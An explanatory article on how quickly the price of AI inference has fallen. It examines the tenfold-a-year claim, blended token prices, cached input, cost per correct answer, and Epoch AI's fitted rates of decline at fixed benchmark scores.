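# The falling price of AI inference: how fast it has fallen and how far the trend can be projected

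## What AI inference costs and where the tenfold figure came from

AI inference is the running of a trained model to produce output, such as an answer or computer code. The developer bears the cost of training the model beforehand, but inference takes computing power that somebody has to pay for every time the model is used. The price of inference at a given level of capability has fallen rapidly since 2021. People in the industry often put the fall at tenfold a year, though published estimates run from less than twofold to 900-fold. The tenfold figure comes from a short blog post for a venture capital firm in November 2024 and a short essay by the head of OpenAI three months later, both based on little data.

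### Tokens and their prices

Businesses and programmers mostly buy inference through an API, which lets their software send text to a model and get text back. They pay by the token, a fragment of text. A token is about four characters or three quarters of an English word, according to the rule of thumb in *Pricing*, the price guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A million tokens is therefore about 750,000 words.

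AI developers split text into tokens in different ways, which affects how much the same text costs to process. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the software developer Simon Willison noted that it needed 4.4 times fewer tokens than its predecessors for text in Gujarati, and 1.1 times fewer for Spanish. This was a large price cut for people writing in Gujarati, but it does not appear in the price per token.

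Sellers charge separately for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). Output costs more because a model can read a long text in one pass but has to write one token at a time. On the current Claude and GPT-6 models, output costs five times as much as input. Sellers also set a separate price for cached input, which is text they have stored in processed form. An AI system working through a long task sends the same instructions and history back to the model at every step, and caching lets the seller avoid processing them again. Reading cached input usually costs a tenth of the normal input price or less.

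Anthropic works through a sample bill. A programmer spends an hour with Claude Opus 5, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and gets through 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output. The input costs 25 cents, the output 37.5 cents, and a charge for running the session adds 8 cents, which makes 70.5 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the input costs 7 cents and the total drops to 52.5 cents. (The example leaves out the fee for storing the text in the first place, which is at least 1.25 times the input price.)

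These are all list prices, and many buyers pay something else. Anthropic charges half price for batch jobs, where the customer can wait for the answer, and double for its fast mode. Large customers negotiate private discounts.

To compare models, analysts usually squeeze the separate prices into one blended price. Claude Fable 5.2, which went on sale in November 2026, makes a good example. On the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the price is $8 per million tokens for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. The traditional blend takes three parts input to one part output and ignores the cache:

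(3 × $8 + 1 × $40) / 4 = $16 per million tokens

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, used to blend prices that way. Under the current version of Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* the mix is seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output, which is closer to what a long automated task consumes:

0.7 × $0.20 + 0.2 × $8 + 0.1 × $40 = $5.74 per million tokens

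The same model on the same day is nearly three times cheaper under the second formula. The choice of formula also affects measured trends. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut the cached price by 75% when it replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, but left the input and output prices unchanged. The three-to-one blend stayed at $20, while the newer blend fell from $7.70 to about $7.18. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in its own tests that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5. Because no token price had risen, the new model must have used more tokens.

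OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens and GPT-6 Astra at $10. This hundredfold gap makes sense only alongside some measure of what each model can do. The field relies on benchmarks for this, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to score every model. The tenfold figure is based on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects. Each problem has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%.

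Two kinds of model make prices harder to compare. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) can be downloaded by anyone, so any company with the hardware can sell access to it without having development costs to recover. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* counts that working as output whether or not the seller returns its text, so a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer.

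### Converting one rate into another

Authors report price declines in several forms, and it is easy to misjudge how they compare. The annual reduction factor, F, is the price at the start of a year divided by the price at the end. The percentage fall is 1 − 1/F. The log rate, the yearly drop in the natural logarithm of the price, is ln F. The halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln F.

| Annual reduction factor | Fall in a year | Log rate | Halving time | Reduction after three years |
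|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 40% | 0.51 | 16.2 months | 4.7-fold |
| 3 | 67% | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 27-fold |
| 5 | 80% | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 125-fold |
| 10 | 90% | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 1,000-fold |
| 50 | 98% | 3.91 | 2.1 months | 125,000-fold |

Percentages make fast price declines look more alike than they are. Annual falls of 90% and 98% sound similar, but starting from the same price, they lead to prices that differ by a factor of 125 after three years. Log rates are safer for arithmetic because they add. If a price falls 50-fold in one year and twofold in the next, the average annual factor is 10 (the square root of 100). Averaging 50 and 2 gives 26, which badly overstates the trend.

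Most published rates are based on two prices some months apart. The annual rate of decline is the old price divided by the new one, raised to the power of 12 over the number of months between them. Andrew Ng (2024), in *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, calculated the rate for OpenAI's main models. On a blend of 80% input and 20% output tokens, GPT-4 cost $36 per million tokens in March 2023, and GPT-4o cost $4 seventeen months later. The price therefore fell ninefold over the period, which is a factor of 9^(12/17), or 4.7, per year. This is an annual drop of 79%.

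### A thousandfold in three years

In *Welcome to LLMflation*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Guido Appenzeller (2024) tracked the monthly price of the cheapest model with a given MMLU score since late 2021. He took prices from old web pages in the Internet Archive and scores from developers or outside testers. Where input and output prices differed, he used their unweighted average. He included only models from OpenAI and Anthropic and Meta's open-weight Llama models as sold by other companies.

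Appenzeller tracked the price of reaching two scores, 42 and 83. In November 2021, the only model that reached 42 was OpenAI's GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, reached the same score for $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. His data for 83 start with GPT-4 in March 2023, and by November 2024 the price had fallen about 62-fold. That is roughly twelvefold a year, close enough to the first result for Appenzeller to draw a single trend line of tenfold a year for both scores.

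This evidence is decent but limited. A score of 42 is closer to guessing than to a good mark, and few buyers in 2024 wanted a model that weak. OpenAI also had no rival at that level in 2021, whereas by 2024 several companies were selling access to the same free-to-download models. Some of the thousandfold fall must therefore come from lower profit margins, and Appenzeller lists competition between hosts of open models among the causes. He also acknowledges that developers may have trained their models on MMLU questions, deliberately or by accident, and that he may have missed cheaper models.

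Using a plain average of input and output prices has a smaller effect. It puts GPT-4's launch price at $45 per million tokens, compared with Ng's $36, and reduces Ng's ninefold price drop to about sevenfold, because output prices fell less than input prices.

Appenzeller called the future pace of the price decline "very hard to predict" and said it might slow, a warning that people who quote his post tend to omit. The fall in computing costs during the PC era had a couple of steady causes, chiefly the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He attributes the fall in inference prices to half a dozen separate causes, some of which have an obvious limit. One is quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer binary digits. He estimates that going from 16 bits to 4 makes a model at least four times cheaper to run, but developers can make that reduction only once.

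### The 150-fold example

Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the same rate in *Three Observations*, a February essay on his blog. He wrote that the cost of using "a given level of AI" falls about tenfold every 12 months. He compared this with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months (an annual factor of about 1.6, close to the top row of the table above). His only evidence was that the price per token fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024.

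The prices OpenAI charged at the time do not support this. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*. GPT-4o started at $5 and $15, according to Willison, and dropped to $2.50 and $10 in August 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts GPT-4o prices and quadruples output tokens*. The input price therefore fell at most twelvefold and the output price at most sixfold, so no weighting of the two can produce a 150-fold drop.

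GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap relative of GPT-4o, fits much better. OpenAI released it in July 2024 at 15 cents for input and 60 cents for output (OpenAI, *GPT-4o mini*, 2024). The table uses the same 80/20 blend as Ng.

| Model and date | Input | Output | Blended price | Fall since GPT-4 | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $36 | | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $7 | 5-fold | 4.1 |
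| GPT-4o, August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | $4 | 9-fold | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.24 | 150-fold | 43 |

The match is exact, and the number has a likely source. In September 2024, Dane Vahey of OpenAI told an audience at Bentley University that the price of a million tokens had fallen from $36 to $0.25 in 18 months (Demirkaya, 2024, *OpenAI’s cost dropped from $36 to $0.25 in 18 months*). Altman almost certainly had the mini model's price in mind but wrote the larger model's name. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, repeated the mix-up in March 2026, when he gave GPT-4o's price as 60 cents per million output tokens (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months*).

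If GPT-4o mini were as good as GPT-4, this would only be a writing error. Whether it was as good depends on the test. OpenAI reported that people comparing chatbot answers preferred GPT-4o mini to a version of GPT-4. But it scored 82% on MMLU, one point below the level Appenzeller used to track GPT-4's price, so his data would have excluded it.

Altman's example also doesn't match the tenfold-a-year rule it is meant to illustrate. A 150-fold fall in sixteen months is 43-fold a year, and the figure for the model he actually named is less than fivefold a year. He made a stronger claim at the Federal Reserve in July 2025. *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports him saying that OpenAI had cut the cost of "each unit of intelligence", which he did not define, by more than tenfold a year for five years. Five such years compound to more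 than 100,000-fold. Applied to GPT-3's price of $60 per million tokens, that would mean a price below a tenth of a cent, about a hundredth of what Appenzeller had found eight months earlier.

### Tenfold for what, and for how long

Both claims are out of date because their data stop in 2024. Since then, reasoning models have changed how many tokens an answer takes, and sellers have both raised and lowered their prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. But Willison noted that Google also scheduled a doubling of the price of its Gemini 4 Carbon model for December 1. Anyone using the tenfold figure today has to settle two things that the original claims left vague.

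Appenzeller's tenfold figure is for the lowest price of a fixed and fairly modest MMLU score. The prices of other capabilities need not fall at the same rate. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the price of equal performance has fallen a lot, but unevenly across tasks. Buyers who always want the best model have seen no such fall. GPT-3 in 2021, GPT-4 in 2023 and o1, OpenAI's leading model at the time of Appenzeller's post, each cost $60 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40.

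The other is how long the rate holds. Appenzeller had three years of prices at one score and twenty months at the other, and Altman had a single pair of models less than a year and a half apart. Forecasters often want to look further ahead, and small differences in the rate then become very large differences in price. Claude Fable 5.2 has a blended price of $16 per million tokens. If its level of capability gets cheaper for three years, a million tokens would cost 1.6 cents at the end of 2029 if the price falls tenfold a year, or about $3.40 if it falls by a factor of 1.67 a year.

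## Choosing the price to count and the capability to hold fixed

Before measuring how fast inference gets cheaper, an analyst has to choose which price to count and which capability to hold fixed. The price can be per token, per attempt at a task or per correct answer. The capability can be a score on one benchmark or a point on a scale that combines several. When several companies sell the same model, the analyst also has to choose between the lowest price on offer and the average that buyers pay. These choices can determine whether the price seems to rise or fall. Between April and December 2025, the price per token of reaching a particular mathematics score nearly tripled, while the total cost of reaching it fell by about two thirds.

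### Per token or per task

The price per token is the easiest price to collect, because sellers publish it, web archives preserve it, and finding it doesn't require running a model. It is also a good guide to the cost of jobs that use about the same number of tokens with any model, such as sorting emails into categories.

List price is a poor guide to what reasoning models cost to use, because they differ widely in how many tokens they generate before answering. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared the bills with the list prices. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (adding input and output prices), but the full set of tasks cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2. Gemini generated about 209 million reasoning tokens, and GPT-5.2 about 34 million.

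Gemini also cost more than GPT-5.2, despite its lower list price, on a single competition problem about a lottery, which both models got right. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, or 1.4 cents. Gemini wrote 12,335 tokens at $3 per million, or 3.7 cents. Across all pairs of models and sets of tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of cases. A revised version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, with twelve sets of tasks, reports a share of 32%.

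The cost of an attempt accounts for this, because it multiplies each price by the number of tokens the model used. But measuring it requires running the models, preferably several times. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran each of eight models four times on 500 real programming problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The models also tended to use more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved, so a cost estimate based only on successful runs would be too low.

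### Cached input in agent work

Bai and colleagues studied agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, reading files and running programs. An agent sends the history of the task back to the model at every step, so nearly all the billed tokens are old text charged at the cached price. In the software projects that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) covers, cached reads made up 94.75% of all tokens and output made up 0.36%. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of business use, reports that 99.3% of the input text for Anthropic's Claude Opus came from the cache.

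*Context Has a Price* (2026) gives a formula for the bill:

cost = U + cC + pO

U is the number of uncached input tokens, C the number of cached input tokens and O the number of output tokens. The weights c and p are the prices of cached input and of output, each divided by the price of uncached input. Multiplying the weighted sum by the price of uncached input gives the cost in dollars.

The table shows the cost of a hypothetical agent run that uses 10 million cached input tokens, 0.1 million new input tokens and 0.1 million output tokens. Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached input tokens. Fable 5.1 has the same prices, except that cached input costs $0.25 per million tokens.

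| | Tokens | Cost with Fable 5 | Cost with Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 10 million | $10.00 | $2.50 |
| New input | 0.1 million | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total | 10.2 million | $16.00 | $8.50 |

The bill falls by 47%, but the three-to-one blended price stays at $20 per million tokens, nearly thirteen times the $1.57 that the Fable 5 user pays. The newer blend from Artificial Analysis falls by only 7%, because it is calculated with 70% of tokens cached, while 98% are cached in this job.

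Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimated that the change made the model 70–75% cheaper to use. That is too high for the job in the table, where new input and output account for more than a third of the original bill. It is closer for very heavy users of the cache. The business in the case study put 15.31 billion tokens into Claude Opus and got 20.2 million out, and at Fable prices its bill would have fallen by about 66%. (These sums leave out the fee for storing text in the cache.)

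Counting tokens without their prices can also mislead in the other direction. Caching works only if the prompt begins with the same text the seller has stored. Software that trims an agent's history to save tokens can therefore raise the bill, because the model has to read everything after the cut again at full price.

### The cost of a correct answer

A cheap attempt is no bargain if it usually fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

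cost-of-pass = C / R

C is the average cost of one attempt at a problem, and R is the probability that the answer is right. If attempts are independent, a buyer needs an average of 1/R attempts, at C each, to get one correct answer.

In their data, OpenAI's o1-mini is cheaper per token than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 but more expensive per correct answer. O1-mini cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, while R1 cost $7 per million for both. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, an attempt by o1-mini cost about 7 cents and succeeded 53.3% of the time, while an attempt by R1 cost about 4 cents and succeeded 60.8% of the time.

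o1-mini: $0.07 / 0.533 = 13 cents per correct answer

DeepSeek-R1: $0.04 / 0.608 = 7 cents per correct answer

Averaging over a whole benchmark like this is a shortcut that gives badly misleading results when a model cannot solve some of the problems at all. GPT-4o mini costs a hundredth as much per token as o1, the larger model in o1-mini's family. It got 14.6% of AIME attempts right at about a twentieth of a cent per attempt, so the shortcut gives 0.4 cents per correct answer, against 72 cents for o1. But GPT-4o mini failed most of the problems in all eight attempts, and there is little reason to think another attempt would have helped.

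Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost-of-pass separately for each problem. If the model never succeeds, or if a human expert would be cheaper, they count the human's fee instead, which they put at $20 for an AIME problem. The average cost per problem is then $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.85 with o1. The $14.67 is almost exactly the cost of paying the human for 22 of the 30 problems, so the size of the gap between the models depends on wages. With a fee of $4.55, based on tutoring rates in India, the average costs are $3.34 and $1.29.

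To measure the trend, Erol and colleagues took ten models that came out between May 2024 and the end of January 2025. They ran each of them eight times on up to 128 problems from each of six sets of tasks. After every release they found the cheapest way of solving each problem, by model or by human, and averaged the results. Then they fitted a curve to the averages:

cost = a·e^(−bt) + c

Here t is time in months, and a, b and c are constants. The part of the cost that shrinks, a·e^(−bt), halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) correctly cites these results as declines of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year, since 2^(12/2.6) is 24.5 and 2^(12/7.1) is 3.23.

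The total cost fell more slowly than these yearly figures suggest, because they leave out c, the floor that the curve approaches but never goes below. Both sets included at least one problem that none of the ten models could solve, so the average still included the human's fee at the end. The data also cover less than nine months, and the study uses a single price for each model. It lists GPT-4o from May 2024 at $2.50 for input and $10 for output, although OpenAI was charging $5 and $15 at the time, so the trend misses price cuts on existing models.

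Even so, the same ten models at the same prices give very different rates of decline on two mathematics tests. On most of the easier tasks and knowledge tests, the cost dropped sharply with the first few releases and then levelled off, so no single yearly rate describes the decline well.

Cost-of-pass also assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer for free. Erol and colleagues show the problem by telling a small Llama model to pick letters at random on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The random guesses had a cost-of-pass of about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real entry, o1 with a human to fall back on. But a buyer who could pick out the correct guesses would hardly need the model.

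The remedy is to add the cost of checking to the cost of each attempt. If checking an AIME answer cost $1, even the shortcut would favour the better model:

GPT-4o mini: ($0.0006 + $1) / 0.146 = $6.86 per correct answer

o1: ($0.52 + $1) / 0.725 = $2.10 per correct answer

Cost-of-pass is therefore most useful for work that a computer can check cheaply, such as code with good automatic tests. Where errors can go unnoticed, they may cost far more than the tokens.

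### Spending at a fixed score

If two models have the same success rate, R cancels out of the comparison, so the cost per attempt and the cost per correct answer fall by the same factor. This is a good reason to compare models at the same score.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models at the same score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, but each token cost more, so Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell roughly threefold.

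At $14 per million, GPT-5.2's tokens cost $70. A threefold fall means that o4-mini's cost about $210, or just under $5 per million. Anyone tracking the price per token would have recorded a large increase. In fact the cost of the result was falling at a yearly rate of:

3^(12/8) = 5.2-fold

The 5.2 figure is approximate, because "roughly threefold" could mean 2.5 or 3.5, which would make the yearly rate about 4 or 6.5. The comparison also covers only output tokens and a single pair of models, which Epoch AI chose to illustrate an argument that costs fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates the general trend at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year.

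The cost of reaching a fixed score is one of about ten measures in a July survey by METR (2026), a research group that tests what AI agents can do. METR treats an agent's score as a function of spending, s(x), because many agents do better when they can use more tokens. The cost of reaching a target score is then the smallest x for which s(x) is at least the target. GPT-5.2's cost and score both depend on how long it reasons, and the FrontierMath comparison uses its low reasoning setting.

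This measure is undefined if the agent cannot reach the target at any price. Suppose no model can do a certain job in 2024, one can do it for $50 in 2025, and another can do it for $10 in 2026. The measured decline is fivefold. The change from impossible to $50 was arguably the bigger advance, but it is left out of the series because it has no rate. METR suggests that such cases are common, since new models often achieve scores that their predecessors could hardly have reached at any price. If so, the falling cost of old capabilities captures only part of the progress.

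An analyst can instead fix the budget and compare scores, as most AI evaluations do. Every model then gets a score, including those that would miss a fixed target. But this measures a gain in points rather than a fall in price, and the gain depends on the budget. The budget may be so small that it cuts off a model that was still improving, or so large that every model gets close to full marks. A fixed score is still the natural choice for measuring how fast a capability gets cheaper, as long as the analyst also reports when a model first reached that score.

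### One benchmark or a combined scale

A single benchmark has a clear meaning, and other people can check the result. It suits a buyer whose own work resembles the test. However, developers may train for a popular benchmark, and once most models score close to 100%, their scores no longer show which is more capable. The measured rate of price decline may also be specific to the test, as the gap between the rates for MATH-500 and AIME suggests.

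A scale built from several benchmarks is less sensitive to the oddities of any one of them. It can also cover a longer period if its makers add harder tests as models approach the top scores on the old ones. However, models with equal scores on such a scale can have different abilities. A model that scores 90% in coding and 30% in law has the same average as one that scores 60% in both, but a law firm would not consider the first a substitute for the second, even if it were cheaper.

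The same problem exists inside a single benchmark, because a benchmark is also a collection of tasks. METR tentatively gives two conditions under which an overall pass rate could be a fair summary. One is that all the tasks are equally valuable. The other is that the same tasks are hard for every agent, so that two agents with the same score have solved the same ones. Neither is likely to hold exactly, and both are less plausible for a scale that mixes coding with law.

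The ranking of models by cost also changes from task to task. Chen and colleagues paid $69 to run GPT-5.2 on a test of factual knowledge and $41 to run Claude Opus 4.6, but on AIME problems GPT-5.2 was cheaper, at $6.19 against $9.45. A combined scale is probably the better choice for a general statement about AI prices, but a benchmark close to the work in question is better for forecasting the price of one kind of work, even if it is noisier.

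Cheap models may do better on benchmarks in general than in real use, and adding more benchmarks would not fix that. Epoch AI raises this possibility for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate the output of larger ones. These models seem to be more brittle than one would expect from their scores. If that is right, every estimate based on benchmark scores overstates how fast useful capability is getting cheaper.

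### The lowest price or the average one

Many companies may sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices, partly because some run it faster. Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest price they can find for each model, reasoning that it comes closest to the minimum cost of inference and reduces the effect of buyers paying extra for speed. They exclude prices of zero, which do not reflect what inference costs. Erol and colleagues instead used one company, Together AI, for all their open-weight models for consistency, whether or not it was the cheapest.

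The lowest price shows how little a buyer could pay for a given capability, but it may have little to do with what buyers actually pay. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, finds that many open-weight models with prices near zero get little serious use because developers do not consider them reliable enough. For work such as coding, a few dollars of inference may save an hour of a programmer's time, so there is little reason to look for the cheapest option. A series based on the lowest price could therefore fall quickly because of models that hardly anyone uses.

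The average price paid includes discounts and reflects the models people choose, but it also changes when buyers switch between models. If buyers split their tokens equally between a model at $20 per million and one at $2, they pay $11 per million on average. If they then shift to 20% on the expensive model and 80% on the cheaper one, the average drops to $5.60, although neither seller has changed its price. A shift from chatbots to agents could have a similar effect, because agents use so much cheap cached input.

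Woolf reports an average of this kind from Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to many AI sellers. By October 2026, the average cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level. That is equivalent to a 5.3-fold fall per year, which is close to the FrontierMath figure, but the agreement is a coincidence. The FrontierMath comparison holds the score fixed, while Vercel's customers could switch to better or worse models, and their total spending rose over the same period. Their average is more useful for forecasting AI companies' revenue, but predicting when AI will do a particular job for less than a human's wage requires the lowest price at a fixed level of quality.

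## Measuring the decline from the cheapest model that reaches a score

The most quoted range for the price decline, 9- to 900-fold a year, comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, which Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published in March 2025. For each benchmark score they chose, they tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached it and measured how fast that price fell. Appenzeller had used much the same method four months earlier, but only for two scores on one benchmark, while Epoch AI covered 21 scores on six benchmarks. The resulting rates depend heavily on the length of the period each one covers, and the highest come from periods of less than a year.

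### Fitting a line to record-low prices

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a benchmark and a threshold model, such as GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond. The threshold model's score becomes the target.
2. List the later models that score at least as high, with their release dates and blended prices (three parts input to one part output).
3. Keep only the models that were cheaper than everything before them on the list.
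4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price.

The line has the form

ln(price) = a − b·t

where t is time in years. The slope b is the log rate, and e^b is the annual reduction factor. A straight line makes sense here because a price that falls by the same factor every year is straight on a logarithmic scale.

Two of the six benchmarks test knowledge (MMLU and GPQA Diamond), and two test competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the hardest level of the larger MATH collection). HumanEval tests short programming tasks, and Chatbot Arena rates models by asking people to vote between pairs of answers. The threshold models range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024.

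In the slowest of the 21 fitted lines, including the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, the price falls about ninefold a year. In the fastest, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, it falls about 870-fold a year. The median is about 46-fold, well above the tenfold rule.

Rates vary widely even within one benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell about 40-fold a year, GPT-4 Turbo's 46-fold, GPT-4o's 870-fold and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 250-fold. The declines were faster for the more advanced models, but those models also came out later, so their trend lines cover less time and are less reliable. The difference in rates therefore may not mean that more advanced capabilities get cheaper faster.

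### GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond

GPT-4 answered 33% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly, which is a modest target because guessing would be expected to score 25%. Five later models reached that score, each at a new lowest price. The table gives each model's actual price per million tokens and the price on the fitted line at the same date.

| Model | Release date | Score | Actual price | Fitted price |
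|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 6, 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 26, 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 4, 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 10, 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 13, 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The simplest estimate uses only the first and last prices, which are 640 days apart:

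($37.50 / $0.12)^(365/640) = 26-fold a year

The same sum with the fitted prices gives a much higher rate:

($53.03 / $0.08)^(365/640) = about 40-fold a year

The fitted line starts well above what GPT-4 cost and finishes below what Phi 4 cost, so it falls about 660-fold in total, while the real price fell 312-fold. Most of the real decline happened in the six months from November 2023 to May 2024, when the price dropped from $15 to $0.13. The price fell much more slowly in the eight months before that and hardly moved in the seven months after. The steep drop in the middle of the period makes the least-squares line steeper than the overall decline.

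Other reasonable choices of end date and method also change the rate. The newest model in Epoch AI's data, Gemini 2.0 Flash from February 5, 2025, cost more than Phi 4, so the lowest price was still 12 cents. Extending the period to that date reduces the first-to-last rate to roughly 20-fold a year. Recording the lowest price once a month up to January 2025 and fitting a line to those prices gives about 77-fold a year, because the monthly data contain more points from before and after the steep price drop.

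So the same six undisputed prices can yield a decline of 20-, 26-, 40- or 77-fold a year. The lower figures better answer how much cheaper GPT-4's level became, because they use prices that buyers could actually pay. A fitted line depends less on any single price, which makes it more useful for comparing many series. But the fitted rate alone doesn't show that most of the decline came in one burst, so it helps to report the first and last prices, with their dates, next to the rate.

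The burst also shows that a rate measured over a short period depends heavily on where the period starts and stops. The price fell at a rate of about 11,000-fold a year from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 1.1-fold a year from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Phi 4. Both periods are from the same table, and each lasts between six and seven and a half months.

### How 870-fold a year arises

GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond was 53%. Only four models make up the line for this level, and they span seven months of 2024.

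| Model | Release date | Score | Actual price | Fitted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 53% | $7.50 | $11.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 56% | $6.00 | $5.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 24, 2024 | 61% | $2.19 | $0.93 |
| Phi 4 | December 13, 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.21 |

The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or 62.5-fold. That is a remarkable drop for seven months, but it is a long way from 870-fold. The rest comes from annualizing. The fitted price falls about 53-fold in 214 days, so the exponent is 365/214, or 1.7:

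($11.09 / $0.21)^(365/214) = about 870-fold a year

The 870-fold fall is an extrapolation that assumes the price kept dropping at the same pace for another five months.

Annualizing a decline measured over less than a year also magnifies errors. If the last price had been twice as high, at $0.24, the annualized first-to-last rate over 214 days would be lower by a factor of 2^1.7, or more than 3. Over three years, the same doubling would lower the yearly rate by a factor of only 1.26 (the cube root of 2).

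The 870-fold annual decline in this case depends heavily on Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft that only just reached the target score. If it had scored one point less, the next models to set a record low price would have been DeepSeek-V3, at $0.48 in late December, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.18 in February. The line would then run through five models and fall about 150-fold a year. Phi 4 is also the last and cheapest model on nine of the 21 lines, so the lines are far from independent. Two of the other very high rates, both about 700-fold, are for GPT-4o's scores on the two mathematics benchmarks, and both come from the same four models at the same prices.

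Sorting all 21 rates by the length of the period makes the pattern plain:

| Time from first price to last | Annual reduction factors (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Less than 12 months | 180, 250, 250, 700, 700, 870 |
| 12 to 18 months | 18, 36, 36, 46, 160, 170 |
| More than 18 months | 9, 9, 10, 12, 16, 16, 40, 72, 76 |

The top and bottom rows do not overlap. Every line shorter than a year gives a decline of at least 180-fold, and those longer than 18 months give at most 76-fold.

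The short lines are also the recent ones, so price declines may really have sped up. Epoch AI notes that the fastest drops all came in the last year of its data, and says it is "less clear that those will persist". But short periods could also produce extreme rates before 2024. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens at the end of November 2022, and GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 in early March 2023. This tenfold cut in 96 days annualizes to more than 6,000-fold. The decline was much less steep over the next year and a half, and the full line for GPT-3.5's score on MMLU comes out at 16-fold.

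Short lines are also more likely to be too steep than too shallow. A new capability level has no line until a cheaper model reaches it, so a level whose price barely moves in its first seven months has few or no new record lows and may be missing from the data. A level whose price drops sharply soon after it is first reached appears right away. The missing slow cases would matter much less over three years, since almost every level becomes available from a cheaper supplier in that time.

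Another problem is that many of the lines run from a proprietary model such as GPT-4 to an open-weight one such as Phi 4. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* argues that mixing the two kinds makes it hard to attribute the decline to technical progress. It found that prices fell more slowly among open-weight models alone, and that the rates differed less between quality levels.

### Counting tokens as well as prices

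Epoch AI's 2025 figures are all prices per token, which became a serious flaw once reasoning models were widely used. The later work measures the cost of an answer instead.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI written with Emberson, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, the report tracks the cheapest way to reach it at different dates since 2023. On average the cost fell 47% a quarter, so each quarter left 53% of the previous cost:

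1 / 0.53^4 = about 13-fold a year

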